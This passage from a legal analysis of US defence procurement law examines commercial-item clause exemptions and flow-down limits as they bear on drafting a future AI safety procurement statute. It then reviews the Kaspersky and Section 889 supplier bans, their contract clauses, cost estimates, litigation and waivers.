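Subsection (e) requires the Secretary to put clauses on the lists for prime contracts and subcontracts if they implement any of the following:

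- Chapter 385 of title 10, which includes the Berry Amendment and the specialty metals law.
- Section 5949 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2023, which restricts purchases containing chips from certain Chinese manufacturers.
- Section 805 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2024, which restricts contracts with companies that the department has identified as Chinese military companies.
- Any statute that "specifically refers to this section" and declares itself, "notwithstanding this section", to be "applicable to contracts for the procurement of commercial products and commercial services".

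The old exception for penalties is gone. Under that exception, the old exemption would not have covered a defence-only AI law that fined companies for false test results, even if the law didn't mention the exemption. Now the fine would not put the law's clause on any list, so the sponsor has to use the express wording.

That wording is probably worth including even if the sponsor expects the department to buy custom-built models. Under the department's new Part 212, contracting officers may treat a "nontraditional" defense contractor's goods and services as commercial even if those products do not meet the usual definition. Nontraditional contractors are, broadly, companies that have not recently worked under the government's full cost accounting rules. An AI company that qualifies could build a model specially for the military and still sell it under commercial procedures.

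Commercial procedures should also become more common. Section 1822 of the same act extends the preference for commercial products to contractors and subcontractors as well as agency officials, according to *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition*.

### The missing reference to COTS items

Subsection (e) mentions the lists under subsections (b) and (c)(1), but not the COTS list under subsection (d). The old override protected a law from all three exemption lists. A defence-only AI law that copied the express wording today would be guaranteed a place on the first two lists but could be left off the COTS list.

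If a law required sellers to supply safety test results and the Army licensed an unmodified, widely sold model to run on its own computers, the vendor could argue that the model is a COTS item and that the clause is not on the COTS list. That argument would be much weaker if the Navy used the same model as a hosted service. In 2023 the Department of Defense took the view that a subcontract for installing and maintaining COTS items is a contract for commercial services, not for COTS items. The duty to supply test results could therefore depend on whose computers the model runs on, which has little to do with its safety.

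The department could answer that every COTS item is also a commercial product, so a clause on the general list already applies to it. The vendor would reply that subsection (d) would then have no purpose. The vendor probably has the better argument, because Congress wrote a separate rule for COTS items and worded it differently. Still, nothing in section 3452 stops the Secretary from adding the clause to the COTS list, so the gap matters only if the Secretary does not want to add it.

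Congress may have left the reference out on purpose. The specialty metals law already exempts most COTS items, and guaranteeing that it is listed in full on the COTS list would be in tension with that exemption. A drafter can fix the problem by adding one sentence after the express wording. It could order the Secretary to include the new law's clause on the list required by section 3452(d) as well, for contracts and subcontracts.

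### Passing clauses down to subcontractors

Section 1824 of the same act, now 10 U.S.C. 3459, limits the flow-down of contract clauses to subcontractors (*Limitation on required flowdown of contract clauses to subcontractors*, 2025). The Secretary may not require a clause in a commercial subcontract unless it is on the lists under section 3452 or applies because of subsection (e).

This limit covers "a clause", not just a defence-only clause, while the lists contain only "defense-unique" requirements. Read literally, it could stop the department from requiring the Kaspersky and Section 889 clauses in commercial subcontracts, because those come from the FAR. Congress probably did not intend that, but it did think it necessary to guarantee a place for section 5949, which also applies to other agencies. The sponsor of a government-wide AI law that depends on flow-down would be wise to refer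 to section 3452 as well as the title 41 exemptions.

Some suppliers do not count as subcontractors. Section 3452 excludes agreements for products or services that a contractor intends to use across many contracts and that cannot be tied to a particular one. For example, a contractor might build a logistics tool for the Army that relies on another company's AI model, and access the model through the same account it uses for its private customers. The model's maker would probably not be a subcontractor.

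The older version of this exclusion covered only "commodities". In the rulemaking that ended in 2023, three commenters asked the department to define that word, and two asked it to clarify that the exclusion applied at every level of the supply chain. The new version covers products and services and includes agreements that subcontractors make.

Another commenter in that rulemaking warned that, because of the exclusion, the clauses on specialty metals and American-made goods would no longer apply to some agreements where they were useful. Section 1824 largely addresses this concern. It generally bars the department from requiring clauses in "other supply agreements", but makes an exception for laws covered by subsection (e), which include chapter 385 and would include an AI law with the express wording. That wording could therefore let the department reach the maker of the model in the logistics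 example, while adding the law to the subcontract list alone would not.

(Congress made a small drafting slip here. Section 3459 says that section 3452(c)(2) defines "other supply agreement", but that paragraph defines only "subcontract". The phrase presumably means the agreements that the definition leaves out.)

Section 1824 restrains the department but not its contractors, so a large contractor can still put unlisted clauses in its subcontracts. It may prefer to do so if that is easier than working out which clauses are required. After the department proposed its first rule on the lists in 2018, three commenters asked it to forbid the practice. The final rule, in 2023, prohibited contractors from passing down clauses under certain conditions.

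### How far the department has got

The limit on subcontract clauses applies only to subcontracts that companies sign after the lists appear in the DFARS, and it is doubtful whether the lists have appeared. The department's rewritten Part 212 contains three tables, which HKA's *Government Contracts* describes as provisions and clauses for commercial purchases. The first table has fifteen provisions, ranging from a certificate on American-made goods to a representation about forced labour in Xinjiang.

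These tables could become the lists Congress asked for, but it is doubtful that they already are. The memorandum that introduced them cites two executive orders and a White House budget memorandum, but not section 1821. The Department of War's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* (2025), published under the administration's new name for the department, dates the rewritten part to December 18, 2025, the day section 1821 became law. The first table also includes requirements that are not unique to defence, such as the Buy American rules.

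Another problem is that the department issued the rewrite as a deviation. Such deviations are not yet part of the DFARS text, according to Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*. A subcontractor that wanted to refuse an unlisted clause would have to argue that a table in a deviation counts as a list in the DFARS. The separate limit on other supply agreements does not depend on publication, so it appears to be in force already.

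Section 3452 sets no deadline for the lists, which may explain why the department has moved faster on other provisions. *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* reports that in July 2026 the department revised its rules on negotiated contracts to implement several other sections of the same act. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) implemented part of section 805, one of the guaranteed laws, on June 29, 2026.

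Within days, the Chinese technology company Alibaba won a court order. The Department of War (2026) then told contracting officers not to rely on the department's list to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company. A guaranteed place on the clause lists does not protect a law from that kind of court challenge.

Congress is considering further changes in the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee released his draft in early June 2026, according to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *The BAP Moves Forward for TRICARE Beneficiaries* (2026). According to the summary in the committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, one amendment to section 3452 would stop clauses written for negotiated contracts from applying to a commercial contract if a commercial clause already dealt with the same matter.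 The amendment would not add the COTS list to subsection (e).

The draft would also create a team of experts to reduce the backlog of unfinished DFARS rules, with monthly briefings to Congress until no case is older than 180 days, which could speed up the lists. The Senate's own bill, S. 4784, is in committee, according to PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. As of September 22, 2026, section 3452 had not changed since December 2025. Until Congress passes the new act, the sponsor of an AI safety law could ask for the same bill to include a reference to subsection (d).

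## Banning a named supplier: the Kaspersky law

A drafter also has to decide whom the law should bind. Congress took the most direct approach with the Kaspersky ban, which names one company and forbids the whole federal government to use its products. Officials then had to turn that short prohibition into duties for every other company that sells to the government. Congress also took a constitutional risk by singling out one company.

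### Why Congress acted

Kaspersky Lab, based in Moscow, sells antivirus and other security software around the world. In 2017 US officials and members of Congress began to warn that Russia could use the company's products to get into federal computers. Judge Tatel (2018) recounts in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* that when Senator Marco Rubio asked the heads of six intelligence agencies whether they would install Kaspersky software on their own computers, all six said no. In September the Acting Secretary of Homeland Security ordered most agencies to begin removing Kaspersky-branded products within 90 days.

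Jeanette Manfra, a senior official at the department, gave a House subcommittee three reasons for the order. Some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence. Russian law let the intelligence agencies demand the company's help and intercept communications that crossed Russian networks. And antivirus software has unusually broad access to the computer it protects, so an attacker who controlled it could do a lot of damage. Another witness said Russia could gain access through Kaspersky even if the company did not knowingly cooperate.

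The public case for the ban was about what Russia might do. In a complaint filed a few months later, Kaspersky Lab (2018) pointed out that Homeland Security officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that the company had ever helped anyone breach a government system.

In July 2017 the Senate Armed Services Committee recommended a ban that covered only the Defense Department. Senator Jeanne Shaheen then proposed extending it to all federal agencies, and Congress put a version of her amendment into the annual defence authorization act as section 1634.

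### What section 1634 forbids

Since October 1, 2018, section 1634 has barred every federal agency from using hardware, software or services that Kaspersky developed or supplied, even if the company was responsible for only part of them. The ban also covers products and services from any successor to the company, any entity that controls it, is controlled by it or is under common control with it, and any entity in which it has majority ownership. An agency also may not have another agency use the software on its behalf.

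Section 1634 is broader than the Homeland Security order, which applied only to Kaspersky-branded products and exempted national security systems. It also has no end date. Because it forbids use, agencies had to remove copies they already owned as well as stop buying new ones.

But section 1634 places no duties on contractors. A company could run Kaspersky antivirus on its own computers, or sell an agency a product containing Kaspersky code, without violating the statute. Officials had to create contractors' duties through the FAR.

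### The duties in the contract clause

The new clause, 52.204-23, took effect on July 16, 2018, eleven weeks before the statutory ban. The Washington Times (2018) described the rule as broadening the ban to cover government contractors. According to the June 2018 notice in the Federal Register, a contractor that accepts the clause has four duties:

- It must not provide a "covered article", meaning a banned product or service, that the government will use on or after October 1, 2018.
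- It must not use a covered article from that date to develop "data or deliverables first produced in the performance of the contract".
- If it learns that it has provided a covered article, it must report this within one business day and send a fuller report within ten business days after that.
- It must put the substance of the clause in all its subcontracts, including those for commercial items.

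The second duty goes further than the statute. Suppose a consulting firm writes a study for an agency on laptops protected by Kaspersky antivirus. The agency never runs the antivirus itself, so it has arguably complied with section 1634. The firm may still have broken the clause, although it could argue that the antivirus only protected the laptops and played no part in developing the study. Officials asked for comments on whether they were right to cover this kind of use, but nobody addressed the question. Under the clause, the firm can still use Kaspersky software in work unrelated to the contract. Congress closed that kind of gap for Chinese telecommunications equipment in Part B of Section 889.

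The fourth duty passes the whole clause down to subcontractors. Besides meeting the reporting requirement, a subcontractor must keep Kaspersky products out of what it supplies and out of its work on deliverables. This duty is easy to misread because officials wrote in the introduction to the rule that the reporting requirement flows down.

In the first report, the contractor identifies the contract, the supplier, the brand and the model. In the second, it must describe what it did to prevent the problem, why that failed and what it will do differently. A contractor that took no precautions would have to admit this in writing, which gives it a reason to check its products in advance. The law firm McCarter & English advised clients to check their supply chains for any connection to Kaspersky and to get written assurances from subcontractors, although the clause does not explicitly require either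 step.

The clause also doesn't require a seller to state in its offer that its product is free of Kaspersky code. The Section 889 rules later required such a statement for banned equipment. If the contractor doesn't look for Kaspersky code, or looks and misses it, the agency may never find out about it.

### Components and very small purchases

Much of the clause's reach comes from its definition of a covered article. The definition includes anything that Kaspersky or a related entity develops or provides, any product or service that incorporates something they developed or provided "in whole or in part", and any product with components that use hardware or software they developed, even partly.

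For example, a firewall sold under a US company's name is a covered article if it includes file-scanning software licensed from Kaspersky. If another company builds that firewall into a larger network system and sells the system to an agency, the system is also a covered article, because one of its components uses Kaspersky software.

The definition sets no minimum amount of Kaspersky code, so a few lines in a minor feature would be enough to trigger the ban, even if they could not give anyone access to government data. This makes the ban hard to evade, but it also requires a seller to know a great deal about products it did not build. A seller of off-the-shelf software may have no contractual right to ask its suppliers what code they used.

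Officials later updated the definition of a covered entity. Under the current text, in *Subpart 4.20 Prohibition on Contracting for Hardware, Software, and Services*, a successor includes the same company under a new name, such as "Kaspersky" without the "Lab". A company that Congress bans by name can change its name, so it helps if the definition covers new names from the start.

The 2018 rule also covers micro-purchases, the smallest class of federal purchase. Agency staff often make these with a government charge card, generally without a contract containing the usual clauses, so the new clause would have missed many of them. Officials therefore amended the FAR's section on micro-purchases to bar agency staff themselves from buying hardware, software or services from Kaspersky that the government would use after the ban began.

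The statute has no minimum value, so an agency that used a single copy of the software would violate it. Small purchases matter because antivirus software is cheap enough for one employee to buy a licence for one computer, where the software would have the same broad access as if the agency had bought thousands of copies.

An instruction to the buyer gives weaker protection than a contract clause, though. It should stop an employee from ordering a product sold under Kaspersky's name. But an employee who orders the firewall in the earlier example will probably not know what is inside it, and the seller has made no promise about its contents.

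### The burden estimates

Officials counted 97,632 companies and other entities that received new federal awards in fiscal year 2017, of which 74 percent were small. They estimated that 5 percent of contractors, or 4,882, would have to report a covered article. They assumed each of these contractors would file five reports a year and spend an hour and a half on each report, for a total of 24,410 reports and 36,615 hours a year.

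These figures leave out much of the cost. An hour and a half may be enough to look up a product and write a report, but the estimate includes no time for the other 95 percent of contractors, who also have to check what they sell even if they find nothing to report. The estimate is also based on entities that received awards directly, although subcontractors have the same duties. Officials said the nature of the ban made it impossible to exempt small businesses or give them more time.

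They did not explain where the 5 percent came from, and they asked the public whether it was reasonable. In the final rule of September 2019, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2019), they updated the number of entities to an average of 93,792 and used 5 percent again. The clause had been in force for more than a year by then, but they did not say how many reports contractors had filed. It is unclear whether the government has ever published that number.

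The rule gives no count of the reports contractors have filed, so nobody can tell from it how well the clause works. Thousands of reports would suggest that Kaspersky code was common in other companies' products and that contractors were finding it because of the clause. A handful might mean that the code was rare, that contractors had removed it in time, or that they were not looking. A drafter who wants evidence about a similar duty should require officials to publish the number of reports each year.

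### The list of banned products

The ban would have been much easier to follow if the government had told contractors which products contained Kaspersky code. In the 2018 notice, officials asked how a public list of these products might work, including whom to contact before listing a product and whether to treat an original manufacturer differently from a reseller or a firm that customises the product. They also asked how long a product should stay on the list, and whether its maker should be able to show that a newer version was free of Kaspersky code.

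Only three people or organisations commented on the rule, and one comment was outside its scope. One commenter asked for a specific list of covered articles or entities to reduce the burden on contractors, but nobody answered the questions about how to run it. In 2019 officials concluded that a definitive list was "impractical, particularly in regulation", because products keep changing and another company may add or remove Kaspersky software at any time. They said ownership changes caused similar problems for a list of related entities. They planned to discuss how to share information with the staff of the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a government body that deals with supply-chain risks.

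This answer is only partly convincing. A complete list would go out of date, and a wrong entry could hurt an innocent manufacturer. But every contractor faces the same changing products with less information than the government has. The clause also requires contractors to report the brand and model of each covered article they find, so the government receives the information needed for a partial list. Officials could have published confirmed cases as a warning and said that a product's absence from the list proved nothing. Without such a list, one contractor may spend weeks finding what another has already reported.

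### The constitutional risk of naming a company

The Constitution forbids Congress from passing a bill of attainder, which in England was an act of Parliament that sentenced a named person to death without a trial. US courts have read the ban to also cover lesser punishments imposed by a legislature, such as banishment, confiscation of property or exclusion from a profession.

The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that apply to specific people and punish them. A statute that names a supplier almost certainly meets the first condition, and the government conceded this when Kaspersky and Huawei sued. The courts therefore had to decide whether the bans were punishments. They assumed, without deciding, that the prohibition on bills of attainder protects companies.

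Kaspersky brought one suit against section 1634 and another against the Homeland Security order. A district court dismissed both, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the dismissals on November 30, 2018. The suit against the order failed because section 1634 banned everything the order banned and more, so cancelling the order would not have helped the company.

Huawei challenged Section 889, which restricts federal purchases of its equipment and federal contracts with companies that use that equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Huawei v. United States* (2019) identifies the bill-of-attainder claim as the company's main argument. A federal judge in Texas rejected that claim in February 2020, relying heavily on the Kaspersky decision (Mazzant (2020), in *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. et al v. United States of America*).

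Courts use three tests to decide whether a law is a punishment. The functional test, which usually matters most, is whether the law reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment, given the burden it imposes. The burden counts against the law only if it is so excessive that the stated purpose looks like a cover for punishing someone.

Kaspersky argued that Congress could have chosen a milder option, such as setting an end date for the ban, allowing the company's services or requiring it to leave Russia. It said Congress could also have relied on debarment, the process by which agencies exclude a company from future contracts after giving it a chance to respond. Tatel replied that debarment would have left installed copies on federal computers. Contractors could also have kept buying Kaspersky's antivirus software for their government work, because the rules on subcontracting with a debarred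 company exempt commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) items.

Kaspersky also argued that Congress should have written a general law covering any security company with similar links to Russia. The court held that Congress could deal with the most urgent threat first, because experts had warned about Kaspersky in particular. Section 1634 also ordered a wider review of how agencies remove suspect products, which supported the court's conclusion.

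Huawei argued that Congress could have banned only equipment that failed specified design standards or independent security tests. Mazzant accepted the House intelligence committee's 2012 warning that the testing programmes of the time could create "a false sense of security". He added that Huawei had produced no evidence that the programmes had improved since. Congress could therefore choose a ban over testing without the ban counting as punishment. Opponents of a testing requirement for AI models could cite the committee's warning, although it concerned telecommunications networks and is now fourteen years old.

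Some of the judge's reasoning about Huawei is less persuasive. He said that the ban was not permanent, partly because it appeared in a defence act that Congress re-examines each year. But Section 889 does not expire when Congress passes the next act. His stronger points were that the Director of National Intelligence can waive the ban and that officials can add other companies to it.

Under the **historical test**, courts compare the law with punishments legislatures used in the past. Kaspersky said Congress had branded it disloyal, as legislatures once did to former Confederates and communists. The appeals court answered that a damaged reputation affects a company differently from a person, because a company's reputation is a financial asset. It called the ban "no more than a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere", and emphasised that everyone else could still buy the company's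 products.

That comparison fits Section 889 less well, because a customer that stops buying from a supplier does not usually refuse to deal with the supplier's other customers. Huawei argued that companies wanting federal contracts would stop buying its equipment, but the judge treated this as an indirect effect, which earlier cases had not counted as punishment. He also noted that Huawei could still do business with other customers in the United States and in 169 other countries and regions.

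Under the **motivational test**, a court looks at whether the legislative record shows that Congress meant to punish. The evidence must be unmistakable, and a few angry remarks are not enough. Senator Shaheen had called Kaspersky's links to the Kremlin alarming, which the court read as a concern about security. Huawei had stronger evidence, because one senator had said that the only fitting punishment was the "death penalty", meaning putting the company out of business in the United States. The judge in that case decided that such comments did not represent Congress as a whole. He also pointed out that Congress had dropped a long set of findings about Huawei from the bill before passing it, and that those findings concerned security risks anyway.

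These decisions give Congress broad freedom to name a supplier, but only one comes from an appeals court, and both involved companies that officials linked to a foreign adversary. A domestic company might do better in court if Congress named it because of something it had done. The Huawei opinion describes a New York law that a federal appeals court struck down as a punishment. That law declared that the utility Consolidated Edison had failed to take reasonable care before a power outage, and barred it from charging customers for the cost. If Congress barred an AI company by name over one accident and wrote a finding of fault into the statute, the company would have a stronger claim than Kaspersky or Huawei had. A sponsor could reduce the risk of the law being struck down by describing a continuing danger to government systems, and by including a waiver and a way to add other suppliers.

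### What the 2024 sales ban added

Private customers in the United States could keep buying Kaspersky products for almost seven years after the Homeland Security order. The Commerce Department ended this on June 20, 2024, after a multiyear investigation. Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024) explains that the department barred the company from providing antivirus software and cybersecurity products or services, directly or indirectly, in the United States or to US persons. The ban on new transactions began on July 20, according to Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Issues First-Ever ICTS “Final Determination” Banning Kaspersky Cybersecurity Products*.

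The department issued the ban, its first of this kind, under a 2019 executive order on the supply chain for information and communications technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* considered whether the transactions posed an "undue or unacceptable risk" to national security or to the safety and security of US persons. The department could therefore consider the danger to a hospital or a household as well as to a government agency.

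The sales ban is narrower in one respect, covering antivirus and cybersecurity products, while the purchasing ban in section 1634 covers everything Kaspersky makes. The purchasing ban remains in the FAR, at *4.2002 Prohibition* in the edition that took effect on March 13, 2026.

But a purchasing ban can only change what the government buys and what its contractors do under their contracts. The sales ban applies to Kaspersky itself, whoever the customer is. It does not depend on a contract clause or a subcontractor's honesty, and the exemptions for commercial products do not affect it because they concern procurement laws. It also covers new sales to contractors for their private work, which clause 52.204-23 did not. Because an executive department imposed the sales ban after an investigation, the constitutional ban on punishment by Congress would probably not apply.

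The Commerce Department's decision also had a much larger effect on Kaspersky than Section 1634, through which the company had lost one important customer. International Trade Insights reported that after the decision, Kaspersky announced it would gradually close its US operations from July 20, 2024, because its business there was no longer viable.

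## Banning equipment and the companies that use it: Section 889

The Kaspersky clause leaves contractors free to run the software in their private work, but Congress was stricter about Chinese telecommunications equipment. Section 889 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, signed on August 13, 2018, contains two bans. Since August 13, 2019, Part A has barred agencies from buying products and services that depend on the equipment. Since August 13, 2020, Part B has barred them from contracting with companies that use such products and services for any purpose.

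Part B is therefore a useful precedent for using procurement law to change how a company behaves outside its government work. It is also much harder for companies to follow and for officials to check than the Kaspersky ban.

### The banned equipment

Section 889 names five Chinese companies. It covers all telecommunications equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, but covers video surveillance and telecommunications equipment made by Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua only for public safety, the security of government facilities, the surveillance of critical infrastructure and "other national security purposes". The ban includes the subsidiaries and affiliates of all five, and telecommunications or video surveillance services that they provide or that use their equipment.

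These purpose limits are hard to apply. A Hikvision camera at the gate of an Army base is clearly covered, but it is less clear whether the limits exclude the same camera in the car park of a company that sells the Army payroll software. Officials copied the limits into the FAR in the August 2019 Federal Register notice for Part A without explaining how to decide what a camera is for. A cautious contractor would treat everything from the three companies as banned.

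The Secretary of Defense can add suppliers to the ban after consulting the Director of National Intelligence or the Director of the FBI. The Secretary needs only a reasonable belief that a company is owned or controlled by the Chinese government, or "otherwise connected to" it. But the power is limited to telecommunications and video surveillance, so the Secretary could not use it against a Russian antivirus company or a Chinese company that makes only office software.

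Section 889 is narrower than the Kaspersky ban, which applies to every product that contains a banned part. Under Section 889, the part must be a "substantial or essential component" of a system, or else count as "critical technology" within one. Officials defined the first phrase as any component necessary for a piece of equipment, a system or a service to function or perform properly. Under this definition, even a small, cheap part such as a network card qualifies if the system needs it.

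For "critical technology", officials borrowed a definition from a 2018 law on foreign investment, which refers to export-control lists and includes nuclear equipment and toxins. Officials conceded that some of these categories were unlikely to include any telecommunications equipment, but they thought that sharing a definition with another law was useful and that the extra categories would burden no one. A part can count as critical technology even if the system would work without it.

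### What only Part B reaches

Suppose a software firm sells an accounting package to the Department of Agriculture. The package contains no banned equipment, but the firm's office has a Hikvision camera at the front door. Part A doesn't affect the sale, because the department is not buying the camera or anything that depends on it.

Part B could stop the sale, because the firm uses a security system in which the camera is an essential component. The July 2020 Federal Register notice applies Part B "regardless of whether that usage is in performance of work under a Federal contract". The firm's one decent argument is that a camera at a private office serves none of the listed purposes and so is not banned equipment. That argument would not help if the camera sent its pictures through a Huawei router, because the law's list of purposes does not apply to Huawei equipment.

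Part B applies even to micro-purchases, so the department could not buy even one copy of the package. The ban may also apply if the firm's landlord owns the camera. When officials asked the public for comments, they gave landlords as an example of someone else providing equipment that a contractor uses "within meaning of the statute".

The firm has to remove the camera or give up its federal customers, even if it keeps the camera away from the staff who work on federal contracts. Replacing one camera is easy, but a company with offices around the world may have a harder time. Officials asked what companies do in countries where the banned equipment is common and there may be no alternative.

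| | Part A | Part B |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | August 13, 2019 | August 13, 2020 |
| What agencies may not do | Buy products or services that depend on banned equipment | Contract with a company that uses such products or services |
| The camera at the software firm | Not covered | Covered, if it counts as banned equipment |
| Subcontractors | Bound through flow-down | Not bound |
| Last possible day of an agency waiver | August 13, 2021 | August 13, 2022 |

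### How a seller complies

Officials originally divided the duties among three FAR texts. Provision 52.204-24 contains the representations a company makes with each offer, 52.204-26 contains an annual version, and clause 52.204-25 contains the duties that continue during the contract. Agencies have since moved to shorter replacements that keep most of the duties the same.

A company making an offer must first state whether it "will" or "will not" provide banned equipment to the government. Since August 2020 it has also had to state whether it "does" or "does not" use such equipment. A company that answers "will" must give the brand, model, maker and proposed use. Officials wanted these details partly so they could judge for themselves whether a part was a substantial or essential component. The software firm would answer "will not" to the first question and, if the camera counts, "does" to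 the second.

To reduce repetition across offers, officials added an annual representation for Part A in December 2019. Companies make it in the System for Award Management (SAM), the government's register of suppliers. A company that answers "does not" there can skip the Part A statement in individual offers. Officials planned the same arrangement for Part B, but SAM had not yet been updated when they issued the Part B rule.

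For Part B, a company may answer "does not" if it has made a "reasonable inquiry" and found nothing. It must look for information it already has about who made or provided the equipment it uses. Officials expected this to be mainly documents and other records. The company does not need an internal or outside audit.

The software firm would therefore check its purchase records. If an invoice names Hikvision, the firm has to disclose the camera. But if it bought an unbranded camera from a local installer, and the invoice names only the installer, the firm could honestly answer "does not" while still using the camera. The standard spares small firms expensive searches, but gives them little reason to keep good records or question their suppliers.

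Companies can get some help from the System for Award Management (SAM), where the government lists the banned companies and their known subsidiaries and affiliates. But the entries identify companies, not products, so they would not help a firm recognise a banned company's camera sold under another name. Officials never offered contractors a comparable list for Kaspersky.

A contracting officer can accept a "will not" or "does not" answer without checking it, unless there is reason to question it. If a contractor discovers banned equipment during the contract, or is told of it by a subcontractor or anyone else, the contractor must report it within one business day under clause 52.204-25.

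### Subcontractors, suppliers and affiliates

The Part A ban passes down to all subcontractors, but Part B does not. Officials reasoned that Part B concerns the "entity" with which an agency "enters into a contract", and an agency has no contract with a subcontractor. So a subcontractor could write half of the accounting package in an office that uses Hikvision cameras without putting the sale at risk.

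Part B still affects some suppliers indirectly, because it covers a contractor's use of a service that uses banned equipment. Suppose the software firm rents servers from a hosting company whose network depends on Huawei switches. The hosting company has broken no rule, but the software firm is using a service with banned equipment as an essential component, so it may have to choose between the hosting company and its federal customers. For this reason, officials told contractors to examine their suppliers. The reasonable-inquiry standard limits the effect, since a firm that rents servers will often have no records about the switches.

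Nor does Part B reach a contractor's affiliates. The rule applies only to the legal entity that signs the contract. The software firm's owners could set up a subsidiary for federal work, in an office without banned equipment, and keep the cameras at the parent company. (The subsidiary would have to be careful about sharing the parent's phones or network, because it would then be using them itself.)

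Officials knew about this gap and said in July 2020 that they were considering extending the ban and the representation to a company's parents, subsidiaries and affiliates in the United States by August 2021. They asked companies how that would affect them. The text that agencies now use, which appears in the Department of Energy's *Part 40* (2026), does not extend Part B to these related companies.

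Congress could have settled both questions by defining "entity" in the statute. A drafter who wants to bind a whole corporate group, or everyone who works on a product, should say so, because officials under pressure to limit costs will probably choose the narrower reading.

### What officials expected it to cost

For Part A, officials found that an average of 95,223 entities won federal contracts each year in fiscal years 2016 to 2018, 73 percent of them small. They assumed that twice as many entities would make offers and that about 10 percent of offerors would have to give details of banned equipment. They expected 5 percent of contractors to report finding such equipment during a contract. They estimated that each representation would take about six minutes on average, and that all representations together would take about 821,000 hours a year.

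A year later, officials assumed that each Part B representation would take three hours and that each of 102,792 contractors would make 378 a year, the average number of federal awards per company that received any. At $94.76 an hour, that comes to $11 billion, nearly all of the $12 billion they gave as the minimum cost to the public in the first year. Most of the rest was for reading the new rules ($813 million) and training staff ($147 million).

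Officials estimated the government's own first-year cost at another $11 billion, assuming that an official would spend three hours reviewing each representation. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the rule that contracting officers may rely on a "does not" answer.

These figures probably overstate the cost of the paperwork. Once the software firm has checked its office, it does not need another three hours for each of its next 377 offers. But the $12 billion is mostly the cost of filling in a form, and it leaves out what could be the larger costs. Officials had no reliable data on what companies would spend on the inquiry itself or on replacing equipment, so they included nothing for either.

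Officials expected the public's cost to fall to about $2.4 billion a year in later years because they counted representations only from new contractors. Existing contractors keep making offers too, so the lower figure makes sense only if the annual representation spares nearly all of them the paperwork. Officials acknowledged "substantial uncertainty" in all of these estimates. Anyone who quotes the $12 billion for or against a similar law should explain how officials calculated it.

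### Industry's objections

Agencies held four public events on Section 889 between July 2019 and March 2020. Companies said they did not understand how far Part B went and asked for explicit guidance. They also worried that an honest mistake could lead to a breach-of-contract claim or a case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that make false claims for payment. Officials responded with the reasonable-inquiry standard. They argued that without a rule, some companies might refuse to sell to the government, and each agency would interpret the law differently.

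Companies in some industries could not easily avoid the equipment. The Rural Wireless Association, which represents small mobile carriers, told the Federal Communications Commission that the law would affect at least a quarter of its carriers. Officials cited this estimate in the 2020 notice to illustrate how little they knew about the law's effects on industry.

They also accepted that some small firms lacked the resources to update their supply chains and information systems. They promised that the annual representation would reduce the burden but did not exempt small firms from the ban.

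Officials expected companies to pass on the expense of complying with Section 889, and some to leave the federal market. They thought the risk of losing commercial firms was greatest in innovative fields such as digital services, where agencies had been trying to attract new suppliers. They also expected some agencies to be unable to meet some of their needs. They argued that a "compelling national security objective" justified these drawbacks.

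That answer is a weak argument by itself, because officials did not estimate the value of the benefits or compare Part B with a narrower ban. But Congress had already set the ban and its starting date, so officials could not have chosen, for example, to cover only contractors that hold sensitive data.

Companies had a stronger complaint about timing. Officials published the Part B rule on July 14, 2020, thirty days before the ban began, and blamed the delay largely on the pandemic. They accepted comments until September 14, a month after the ban began. A fixed starting date can force officials to issue a rule without making them finalize it, and six years later they had still not issued a final rule. According to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, the rulemakings for both parts were among seven open cases that the Council folded into its wider rewrite of the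 FAR in June 2026.

### Exceptions and waivers

Section 889 has two exceptions. The first lets an agency buy a service that connects to someone else's facilities, through arrangements such as backhaul, roaming or interconnection. Backhaul links the core of a network to its outer parts, such as mobile phone towers. So an agency can buy phone service from a US carrier even if some calls will pass through another carrier's Huawei equipment.

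The second exception is for telecommunications equipment that cannot route or redirect users' data traffic or let anyone see that data, the idea being that such equipment is of little use for spying.

In 2020 officials said the first exception applied only when an agency was buying a service, and did not protect a contractor's own use of backhaul or roaming. The software firm could therefore fall under the ban because of equipment in its internet provider's network, even though it had no control over that equipment and probably didn't know about it.

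Congress also allowed waivers, but made most of them temporary. The head of an agency could grant a one-time waiver, case by case, to give a supplier more time to comply. For Part B, the contractor had to provide:

- a compelling reason for needing more time;
- a full description of the banned equipment in its supply chain;
- a plan for phasing the equipment out.

The agency then had to consult the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and confirm that the office had no information suggesting the waiver would materially increase the risk to national security. It had to notify that office and the Federal Acquisition Security Council fifteen days before granting the waiver, and tell Congress within thirty days after granting it. In an emergency, an agency could grant the waiver first and notify them all later.

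Officials expected an ordinary waiver to take at least a few weeks. They noted that an agency in a hurry could reasonably give the contract to a company that did not need one. The software firm would therefore have depended on the department wanting its package enough to wait. To estimate the paperwork, officials assumed 20,000 waiver requests at 160 hours each, but admitted they had no data to support the number.

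Agency waivers could not last beyond August 13, 2022, even for Part B. The Director of National Intelligence can still grant waivers, with no time limit, if they are in the national security interests of the United States. Before the deadline, an agency could argue that its only supplier at a remote overseas site needed another year to replace a phone system. Now it has to convince the Director that a waiver serves national security, which may be difficult for an agency that wants to fix a road or deliver food aid.

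The Defense Department must also follow an older ban, section 1656 of the act for fiscal year 2018, which covers equipment used for nuclear deterrence and homeland defence. It applies to Huawei and ZTE, and to companies the Secretary believes are connected to the Chinese or Russian government. In its July 2026 instructions, the Department of War tells contracting officers to put the related clause in all contracts, expressly including those for commercial products and services.

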